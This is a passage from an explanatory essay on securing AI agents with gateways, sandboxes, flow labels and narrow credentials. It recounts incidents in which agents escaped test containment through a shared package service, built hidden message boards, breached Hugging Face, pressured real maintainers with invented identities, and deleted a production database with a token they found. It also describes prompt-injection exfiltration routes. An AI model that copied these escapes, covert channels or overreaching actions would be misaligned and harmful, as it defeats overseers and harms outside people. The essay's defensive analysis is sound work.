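A gateway can do better if each sub-agent has its own key with fewer permissions, but it is difficult to keep the keys separate on one machine. In all three products, Li and colleagues found that a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. These are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include access keys. When asked to read such a secret, the real model revealed it in nine of 15 runs. Separate keys would therefore help much more if the sub-agents also ran under separate accounts or in separate containers.

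Sub-agents also send reports back to their parents. The software adds a label naming the sender, but in Codex CLI a sub-agent could include a fake label indistinguishable from a real one. Claude Code prevented this by rewriting such labels, and Gemini CLI by enclosing the whole report. The experiment did not test whether a fake label changes what the parent does, but a gateway that reads model traffic should still not base permissions on these labels.

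### Stopping a job and checking its record

An overseer also needs a way to stop what an agent has started. In all five runs, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task and removed it from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its task correctly. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Li and colleagues attribute the unreliable cases to the task's identifier, which referred to the shell that launched the command rather than the command's own process.

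Revoking an agent's gateway key has a similar limitation. It blocks new calls through the gateway, but a process that is already running may not need any. A "task stopped" message is not enough to confirm that every process has ended, so an operator has to inspect the machine's process list, or shut down the container or virtual machine that holds the agent and everything it started.

The agent's own record is also weak evidence. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their session transcripts. When a session resumed, all three products loaded a forged entry as though the user had written it, in all eight runs for each product. The attack requires write access to the user's files, which an agent often has. A gateway's log on another machine is harder to alter, but it doesn't record what a process did after the command started.

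### Limits that bind a process and its children

Operating systems can close much of this gap by attaching limits to a process and applying them to every process that descends from it. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits on Codex cover the programs that its commands start, including package managers and test runners. With such limits, the test program in the GitLab example could not write outside the project or open a forbidden connection, whatever code it loaded. The operating system would block each attempt as it happened, so nobody would have to predict the program's behaviour from a two-word command.

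OpenAI turns the sandbox on in Codex's default permissions mode, while Anthropic leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex's network access is off unless the user enables it. When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, shell commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, and they can reach the network only through a proxy that checks the destination's name. Both vendors' default settings let commands read most files on the computer, which can include stored credentials.

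The sandbox in Claude Code covers only shell commands, so Anthropic also describes ways to put the whole program inside a boundary:

| What runs | With the shell sandbox on | With the whole program in a container or virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and their children | Inside | Inside |
| A sub-agent's shell commands | Inside | Inside |
| Built-in file and web tools | Outside, under permission rules | Inside |
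| Local tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) | Outside, with the user's full access | Inside |
| Shell commands of a background session | Inside if that session's settings enable it | Needs a separate set-up |

Local tool servers are an awkward exception because an organisation may have added them to give the agent safer tools. Anthropic's separate sandbox program can enclose individual tool servers as well as the agent.

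Commands can also run outside the sandbox. Users can exempt programs that don't work inside it. Anthropic warns that if an exempt command runs a script the agent can edit, the agent can decide what runs with the user's full access. Claude may also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. In bypass mode, the rerun normally happens without a prompt, and a rule that already allows the command also allows the rerun. Administrators can turn off these reruns.

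The sandbox protects its own configuration by stopping commands from changing most of Claude Code's settings files. Otherwise, a command might add a tool server or hook that runs outside the sandbox. Users can't exempt individual files from this protection, but they can turn off file restrictions altogether.

### What remains open inside the agent

Li and colleagues rate host sandboxes as meeting all three of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, but they argue that a sandbox doesn't change their verdicts about the agent's interior. If the user's request and a malicious issue both lead to a change in the project folder, the operating system receives the same kind of write in both cases and has no record of which text caused it.

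In Claude Code, sub-agents run in the same process as their parent, so an operating-system limit on that process applies equally to both. The shell commands that sub-agents run are separate processes and could have different limits, but according to Anthropic's documentation, these commands use the parent's sandbox configuration.

A sandbox also cannot undo a half-finished task, recall a message that has already left the machine, or restrict programs that a remote tool server starts elsewhere. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that sandboxing controls whether an agent can obtain information, but not how the agent then uses it. If the test program may read a customer file and contact an approved server, the sandbox also lets it send the file to that server.

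## Can data or requests leave through channels the gateway does not control?

The test program that sends a customer file to an approved server passes every access check, because access control decides only whether a program may access a resource when it makes the request. Information flow control tracks where data came from and limits where it may go after access is granted. A gateway that checks only tool names and arguments provides access control but not information flow control.

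Data can also leave by a side channel, a path that carries information or requests although nobody intended it to. Side channels are hard to list in advance because they are usually things the organisation permits for another purpose.

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the underlying difficulty as the confinement problem. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) recounts a setting in which a customer's program gives confidential data to a service program, and the customer wants a guarantee that none of it reaches the service's owner. Blocking the service's messages to its owner is not enough, because the service could use a covert channel, a path that was never designed for communication. For example, a program could alternately keep the processor busy and leave it idle, and another program on the same machine could read the pattern as ones and zeros. The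 guarantee would require finding and closing every such path, which Lampson suspected was impossible in even moderately complicated systems. As a fallback, he proposed reducing the capacity of any remaining channel as far as the system's usefulness allows. The 2026 note extends the problem from programs with fixed behaviour to trained agents that pursue goals and may look for channels themselves.

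### One permitted service

Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI sent data or requests out through channels the gateway did not control. The company tests how well its models can attack computers, partly to decide what safeguards they need before release. One such test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block this kind of work, so containment depended almost entirely on the environment the agents ran in.

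According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, with separate network controls. Agents in different runs were supposed to work alone. ExploitGym gave them no direct internet access, as OpenAI (2026) confirmed in an update to its first public statement.

The agents had no internet connection but needed to install software packages, so OpenAI ran Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, inside its research network. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory fetched it over the internet from a public registry and kept a copy for later requests. It was in effect a gateway for one kind of traffic.

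### From package store to message board

The misuse began in training runs unrelated to hacking. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it wrote a note into the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents came across such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for fetching packages, which also let them write files that other agents could read, so none of this required a software flaw.

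By 26 May, agents had also found, partly using information from the message board, a flaw that let them make the package service send requests to internet addresses of their choosing. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload that did have controlled web access built a relay on Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, that made web requests for them.

A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. Their heavy use of the service caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the routes the agents had exploited. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same service.

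They also built a new message board, this time by putting messages in folder names. This took only the permissions needed to install packages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The package service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, and agents could notice one another's downloads in the shared store before any of them had written a message. Removing the credential had therefore closed one way of writing to the store, but all the runs still shared the store.

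On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox into the virtual machine that contained it and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the direct connection as designed, but the agent then got out through the package service.

### The missed warnings

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop this earlier. Around 26 May an internal team observed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and correctly identified the package service as both an improvised message board and a way into other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue.

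The outage was the third chance. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised administrator account, treated it as a compromise of one service, and repaired that service. The leaders of the response either did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

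On 27 June the staff already had the right explanation, so better detection alone would not have helped. They seem to have had no rule that unapproved communication between isolated agents is itself a reason to stop a test.

### What the agents reached

Once online, the agents looked for material about their test and inferred that Hugging Face might host some. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials already exposed on the internet and posted them to the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that Hugging Face manages together.

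The agents there used other companies' systems. They took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal and used it as a base, although Modal's own platform was not compromised. They moved data through public text-sharing websites, Hugging Face's own public datasets and, in one case, a service that takes screenshots of web pages. That service returned the data as an image, so a filter that searches text for secrets would not have detected it.

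The harm to customers was fairly low, according to the summary of Hugging Face's detailed timeline reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, and read some operational records of search queries. Other public models and datasets were unaffected.

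By 19 July, agents also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its automated monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged it. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that autonomous agents were responsible but not whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

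On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity by the package service's accounts led OpenAI to its own agents. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the attack, and that it had come across OpenAI's package service in its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

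### How far the accounts support one another

Three organisations worked from partly separate evidence. Hugging Face used its platform's logs and the agents' logs from the hijacked Modal application to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. METR's investigators read the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with OpenAI's account that the research model drove the incident.

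The accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's first statement and Hugging Face's timeline both describe an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to compute their flags, without help from Hugging Face. But the agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they went looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

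Impossible tasks also contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join it. Operators can act on this, because an agent with plenty of time and no legitimate way to finish is the most likely to find a side channel.

METR's check has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. They had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls with faked results, though every case they found was a small experiment. Their investigation did not cover the security damage, the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's repairs. The account of the missed warnings therefore rests mainly on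 OpenAI's word, but it is probably accurate because the company had a strong reason to leave the warnings out.

### Which principles failed

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three failures and treats them as implementation faults, not as proof that external containment cannot work.

The first is incomplete mediation. OpenAI controlled the connections that agents opened themselves, but the package service could open others for them. When an organisation permits a destination, it also permits whatever that destination will do at a caller's request. An inventory of paths therefore has to include everywhere that each permitted service can reach.

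The second problem was that runs that were supposed to be isolated shared writable state. Each could change something that the others could read, which broke the paper's principle of secure information flow. The 1975 list has no principle of that name, but its principle of least common mechanism covers this problem. Making such a service read-only may not be enough, because METR found that the agents also communicated through requests, which left traces in the shared store. A separate store for each run would remove that channel but would mean fetching many packages again.

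The service's access also violated least privilege. It needed to contact only a few package registries so that the agents could install packages, but the agents could use it to contact arbitrary addresses.

The three failures made one another worse. Without the message board, each agent would have had to find the way out alone, and the board would have carried messages only among agents inside OpenAI's network if there had been no internet route.

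### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI's first fix to the package service mostly addressed the specific routes the agents had used, and its second removed the service.

| Weakness | Repairs on 5–6 July | Repairs from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| The package service could send requests to the internet for an agent | Blocked the exploited routes and restricted the types of request | Denied all outbound traffic at first, and removed the service from the environment |
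| Separate runs could write where other runs could read | Removed the shared credential from new runs; the rebuild erased the message board | Disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, before removing the service |
| Warnings did not stop the tests | Opened a security incident, then resumed tests on 7 July | Blocked ExploitGym; responders to a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm |

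OpenAI also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. High-risk code must now run inside a virtual machine, behind two independent layers of network control. This code may not reach the internet directly or through another service, though it may use a cached copy of web content for specific purposes. Additional controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

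The new monitoring includes sensors on the host machines, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent accesses them, and software that reads the models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That monitor was not running during these tests. OpenAI refined its monitoring with hindsight from the incident, so the estimate may not carry over to behaviour nobody has seen before.

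JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws for all its customers, and argues that speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. The July events support this only in part. OpenAI made its first repair quickly, but agents were back on the internet within two days because the shared service was still there. The evidence better supports JFrog's advice that customers should assume agents will find and use any resource they can access. JFrog's example is a leftover upload credential that the agents used as shared memory.

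Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses that had let outsiders run code on its servers, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The intruders had moved through its clusters over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

### Starting from a short list of channels

Some newer designs start with no channels and add a few. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a command shell for agents that runs every command in its own sandbox. The sandbox contains only the permitted folders, and its only network connection is to a proxy that blocks forbidden destinations. Programs inside cannot exchange messages with processes on the host, and they do not inherit the host's environment variables. The same limits apply to any programs that a command starts.

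*Kairos* (2026) draws the boundary around the whole agent, including its model, tools, memory and processes. Any effect the agent has on the outside world must pass through a small, fixed set of channels for files, network traffic and control. The monitor on those channels does not need to distinguish effects caused by a tool call from those caused by a script, which avoids much of the trouble with child processes.

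The design assumes that the gateway controls every channel. It also treats the connection to the model provider as internal and assumes that the provider does not cooperate with an attacker. If the organisation runs the model inside the boundary, it can drop the assumption about the provider. Otherwise, text sent to the provider leaves the organisation, but the design does not count this as a leak.

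Neither design makes a permitted service safe. If OpenAI's package service had been on the approved list, a monitor at the edge of the sandbox would have received requests to an approved destination. To block the harmful ones, it would have needed information about what the service would do with each request.

### Leaks through ordinary features

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven published attacks, two of which show that side channels also exist in everyday products. In Claude Code, Anthropic had mistakenly exempted from approval a command that looked like a harmless network check. The command makes the computer look up the named site's address, which sends a message to an outside server. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read access keys and send them out as part of that lookup. A rule against uploading files would not have covered this, because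 the agent uploaded no file.

The other attack used the memory feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS, which carries information about the user from one conversation to the next. A malicious document or website could plant instructions in this memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server inside requests for an invisible image. Memory was thus a channel through which a stranger's text could affect later sessions that did not involve the original document or website. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* faults the app for letting outside text alter a trusted store and for being able to contact any server even when the user's request did not call for it.

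### Labels that travel with the data

Information flow control would address such leaks by labelling data. Suppose the agent in the GitLab example has the user's task, which the system labels "user"; the contents of issue 745, which strangers can edit, labelled "outside"; and a customer file that the tests need, labelled "customer". One policy rule forbids sending anything labelled "customer" to GitLab. Another could prevent text labelled "outside" from changing the agent's memory, which would have blocked the first step of the ChatGPT attack.

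In an ordinary program, software can track the labels precisely. If one variable holds a customer's name and another holds the word "done", only the first carries the label "customer", and the program may post the second. When a program combines two values, the result gets the labels of both.

A language model combines everything it reads, and nobody can yet determine reliably which input shaped which word of its comment. The only safe assumption at present is that the output carries every label found in the input:

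labels(output) = labels(task) ∪ labels(issue) ∪ labels(file) = {user, outside, customer}

The gateway must now refuse to post the comment, even if it is just the word "done". The rule is this strict because of Lampson's problem. An agent could choose between "done" and "finished" based on something in the customer file, and so reveal one fact about the file in a comment that looks innocent.

After a few steps, nearly everything the agent produces carries every label. Researchers call this label explosion. The policy then blocks almost all useful work, or the operator grants so many exceptions that the labels no longer protect anything.

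*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three lines of research:

- Replace yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information about each input an output contains.
- Remove or alter one input, run the model again and measure whether its actions change. If the comment stays the same without the customer file, the file probably had little influence on it.
- Trace the influence of each input through the model's internal workings.

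All three would produce estimates, whereas the union rule is crude but never omits a label. A gateway that relied on an estimate would need a margin for error, and an attacker would have reason to look for cases where the estimate is wrong.

The size of the labelled pieces also matters. A model processes text as tokens, fragments of a few characters each, and token boundaries do not show where one source ends and another begins. Developers can label text at existing boundaries, such as those between the user's messages and tool results, or label web text by the site it came from. If the customer file never enters the model's context, the comment does not pick up its label. CaMeL, a research system in which the model first writes a program for its task, can keep some data out of the context by storing it in ordinary variables that the model does not read.

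Useful work will still require exceptions. Declassification permits a specified release of sensitive data, such as the number of failed tests without the customer records behind it. Endorsement lets the system trust selected outside text, such as the documentation for a tool the agent has to use, for a stated purpose. Somebody has to authorise each exception, and asking the user every time would again produce too many approval prompts. Digital signatures could reduce the number of prompts by proving who wrote a document, but they do not prove that its instructions are safe, so the gateway would still have to check the resulting actions.

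## Does the agent have more authority than its task needs?

A gateway can refuse only what its policy forbids. Suppose the agent in the GitLab example can reach GitLab only through the gateway, and the policy lets it delete issues because someone once needed that. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to delete issue 745, the gateway checks the request, finds that the policy allows it, and forwards it. The issue is deleted even though mediation was complete and the gateway worked as configured.

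Least privilege limits this kind of damage, but agents usually have far more permissions than their tasks need. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) observe in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that an agent can by default call any of its tools at any time, so a stranger whose text gets into the context may be able to use all of the agent's permissions.

### Permissions for issue 745

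For a browser agent with the task "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", Christodorescu and colleagues describe a policy with three parts. The agent may open issue 745, it may write in the comment box, and it may use nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the list changes:

| Permission | Needed for the comment? | Needed for the summary? |
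|---|---|---|
| Open issue 745 | Yes | Yes |
| Write in its comment box | Yes | No |
| Open an issue that 745 depends on | No | Perhaps |
| Anything else in GitLab or the browser session | No | No |

The right list also depends on the agent's tools. An agent with a comment tool that takes an issue number and a text could finish the first task without reading any outside text. A browser agent has to load the page, which brings whatever other people wrote there into its context.

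The browser agent's context may already contain a planted instruction by the time the user asks for the summary. If the system adds the new permissions to the old ones, the agent keeps a write permission it doesn't need for the summary, and the planted instruction could lead it to post something in the user's name. The reverse order is even riskier, because the agent first reads the issue and then receives write access while the planted text is in its context.

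Basing the new permissions on the context is also dangerous. Someone may comment under the issue that the agent also has to edit another project. The comment may be accurate, or a stranger may have written it to widen the agent's access.

To avoid clearing the context, Christodorescu and colleagues suggest a policy language precise enough for software to calculate how each new policy changes the agent's total permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that removing a permission from such a policy never allows anything the policy previously excluded, as long as the rules keep their meaning and the enforcement works. A system can therefore accept a proposal from anyone, even the model, to drop the write permission, but proposals to add permissions must come from a source that outsiders cannot influence.

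### Why phone apps are easier to confine

Phones already apply least privilege to programs from strangers. Android has a fixed set of permissions, and an app's developer selects the ones the app needs and presents them to the user. This works because most apps have one purpose. Analysts can also read an app's code to find out what it does with each permission and whether the app needs it.

Nobody knows which permissions an agent needs until the user describes the task, because the same agent may fix a bug in the morning and answer the user's email in the afternoon.

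The description is often vague, too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online sign-in, contrasts agents with ordinary software. In ordinary software, a click on a button clearly shows what the user is authorizing, and the click is recorded. An agent may instead receive a scanned invoice with a voice message, or a long email thread topped by a brief instruction. It has to work out both what the user wants and how much authority the user meant to give.

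For now, users mostly have to manage permissions by hand. Christodorescu and colleagues cite OpenAI's advice to enable only the connectors, or links to outside services, that the current task needs. If a user forgets to switch off a connector the task doesn't need, the agent keeps the extra authority.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, using virtual machines to isolate the agents from its other systems. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, so it had also switched off the developers'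 filters against hacking.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases it was narrowly avoided because a person was vigilant.

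Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions were part of a single sustained effort.

No agent tried to break out of its sandbox. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) therefore calls this an authority failure, unlike the containment failure at OpenAI and Hugging Face, where agents defeated the controls around them. The distinction is useful, although one AISI agent did use the anonymity network Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI had still given that agent access to GitHub. The agents needed internet access to download software, but it also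 let them create accounts, post code and write to strangers.

AISI says it judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It also names causes that have little to do with permissions. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it seem impossible within the rules. Other agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it did not think models with alignment training needed such instructions.

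In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether an instruction would have been enough to stop the attack. Using a simulation without internet access, they resumed the most serious run from a summary of the model's earlier work, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it increasingly answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone.

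Adding a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK" greatly reduced attacks, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Operators would normally put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's request, where it might work better. Even so, a rule that fails in some runs is not an adequate replacement for withholding permissions the agent doesn't need.

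Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers suspect held back partly because it more often recognised a possible alignment test. A gateway that asks the agent whether an action is within scope, and trusts the answer, would therefore have missed many of these attacks.

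AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and tests designed on the assumption that a model may exceed its task. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. By 1 October, AISI had made the changes and could resume most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The tighter controls may lead AISI to underestimate an agent's dangerous abilities, because the agent may have less access than a real attacker would.

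### Excess authority in everyday use

Two attacks on the coding agent Devin show how a tool can grant an agent much more access than the tool's purpose requires. Devin had a tool that made programs on its machine reachable from the internet, which is useful for testing a website, but nothing limited which programs the tool could expose. Text planted on a web page led Devin to publish its entire file system and send the address to the attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend restricting the tool to a safe range that only someone outside the sandbox can change, though they note that the safe range may differ from task to task.

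In the other attack, planted text led Devin to send out stored secrets through its command shell and its browser. A coding agent needs both tools, but few coding tasks require it to contact unknown servers or read every secret on the machine. The recommended fix is to block unknown destinations and to withhold files containing secrets unless the task needs them.

The attack on Cursor through a malicious Jira ticket had a similar cause. An agent handling a ticket about one project could also read the developer's cloud credentials elsewhere on the laptop. The missing approval prompts would have mattered less if Cursor could have read only that project's files.

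On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. No attacker was involved. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gave the founder's account about 30 hours later. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When a credential did not match, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a Railway access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed the deletion of production data.

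The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. Crane restored the service from a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company later recovered the data.

Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. But Abdelwahab lists several kinds with limited access, down to a token for one environment of one project, and explains that the token in this incident covered the whole account. Railway concedes that its website did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Crane seems to have been wrong about environments but largely right about operations. Abdelwahab lists no token that can only manage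 domains, apart from a sign-in method for third-party applications, so even a token limited to the right project might have been able to delete that project's database.

Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules told the model not to take destructive steps unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Crane also published the model's admission that it broke its rules. A model can generate one from the conversation alone, so the admission is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, whereas the token's scope is much better documented.

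### Narrower credentials and brokers

A narrow credential limits which objects the agent can reach, what it can do to them, and for how long. In the PocketOS case, limiting the token's operations would have been enough, since managing domains never requires deleting a database. A short lifetime would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it.

Short token lifetimes are also a poor fit for long tasks. South warns that an agent's work may outlast its token, so the software needs a way to get a new one. If the software can renew the token unattended, expiry still makes a stolen copy less useful, but the agent keeps its authority for as long as it keeps working.

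A credential broker is a service that holds the secrets and uses them for the agent, as the gateway in the GitLab example does. Bhushan adds that the credentials it supplies should be short-lived, and that when work passes to another agent or tool, the next credential should carry less authority than the last. South lists this reduction as unsolved for agents that start sub-agents, because no clear mechanisms for it exist yet.

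Using a broker does not settle how much authority the agent should have. If a broker had held PocketOS's account-wide token and forwarded every request, the agent could still have deleted the volume.

Railway's own tool server has some of these features. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may use, and the tokens are short-lived and are not kept on disk. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent cannot go rogue there because the tools are predefined is too strong. An agent can still misuse a predefined tool, for instance by applying the right operation to the wrong project.

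Developers can also divide an agent so that the part that reads outside text has little authority. In Prompt Flow Integrity, by Kim and colleagues, a trusted agent handles the user's request and a restricted one handles data from untrusted sources. The trusted agent receives a reference number in place of the data, and the system runs a further check before the data can affect a sensitive operation. On AgentDojo, a test with planted instructions, the divided agent completed tasks while remaining secure 56% of the time, compared with 28% for an ordinary agent. On a set of operating-system tasks, the rates were 68% and 3%. No attack on the divided agent succeeded in either test. The combined rate does not separate failures caused by the restrictions from failures on tasks that were too hard for the models anyway.

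### The cost of tight permissions

If the policy for the summary covers only issue 745 and that issue turns out to depend on another, the agent can either hand over an incomplete summary or stop and ask for more access. South expects people to face thousands of these requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. Granting broad permissions in advance avoids the requests but gives up least privilege.

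Tight permissions may create a security problem. Impossible tasks contributed to the OpenAI incident, and AISI suspects they also contributed to its own. The agent at PocketOS searched for a token after a credential failed. So if a policy blocks something the task requires, the agent needs a legitimate way to request it.

When nobody can get the permissions exactly right, it helps if people can undo the agent's actions. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay to that interface and now delays the deletion of backups too. These delays interfere with very little useful work. However, delaying deletions does nothing against leaks, because a company cannot recall a leaked customer file, though it can replace a stolen key.

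### From a plain request to a policy

Changing permissions with each task requires translating each request into rules. An administrator can set general limits by hand but can't realistically write a policy for every request, so many research systems use a language model to do it. One of them, Progent, has a special language in which either a person or a model can write rules about tool calls. Christodorescu and colleagues report that in one evaluation, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2% while the agents remained about as useful.

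Results like this do not show that a given policy is correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that systems that use model-written policies typically do not validate them. The gateway then enforces the policy exactly, including any mistakes in it.

The paper proposes a standard for correctness. Let N be the request in natural language and P the formal policy. The two match if, for every action *a* and every situation *s* that can arise,

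P permits *a* in *s* ⇔ N authorises *a* in *s*

The agent has excess authority if the policy P permits something that N does not authorise, and it cannot finish its work if P forbids something that N authorises.

The match is hard to check because N is rarely definite. Two colleagues could reasonably disagree about whether "Comment that we're done" includes closing the issue. Even "issue 745" is incomplete, since GitLab numbers issues separately within each project. The list of possible actions is also open-ended. An operating system's policy covers a fixed set of operations, whereas an agent can combine tools in new ways and visit any web address.

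*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* divides the problem into three parts, all of them unsolved:

- Grounding means fixing what the words refer to, such as which project the user has in mind or which websites count as trusted.
- Checkability concerns the comparison of N with P. Any automatic checker will sometimes misjudge an ambiguous request, but standard forms for requests, or a simpler policy language, might make it reliable enough.
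- Synthesis is the translation itself. The translator should come with a limit on how far P can depart from N, and it should be able to refine P as the task develops.

A policy that matches the request perfectly may still be unsafe. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The request authorises whatever commands the guide contains, and an attacker may have published the guide. The attacker doesn't need to plant an instruction that overrides the user's wishes, because the user asked the agent to follow the page.

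Christodorescu and colleagues propose policy assistants, language models that would discuss unclear requests with the user and decide when to ask for permission. Before the installation, such an assistant could ask which website the guide should come from. No outside text has entered the context at that point, so the assistant can safely use the answer to shape the policy. But a user who asks an agent to find the guide may well not know where the genuine one is.

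## What happens when the gateway fails or has no rule?

Even a carefully written policy has gaps, so a gateway will sometimes receive a request that no rule covers. It may also receive a request while the service that should judge it is overloaded or broken. The gateway must still either refuse the request, which is called failing closed, or let it through, which is called failing open.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a gateway that fails or has no rule should refuse the request, because people notice a wrongful refusal but may not notice wrongly granted access. In the 1975 text that Levchenko reproduces, Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They apply it to the implementation as well as to the visible rules, and many of the failures below occur in the implementation.

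### A tool that appears overnight

Suppose the GitLab server behind the gateway offers three tools: one reads an issue, one adds a comment and one deletes an issue. One organisation allows the first two by name, and another forbids only the third. Their policies have the same effect. The server's maintainers then add a tool that transfers a whole project to another owner.

| | Allowed: read, comment | Forbidden: delete |
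|---|---|---|
| Monday: the agent tries to delete issue 745 | Refused | Refused |
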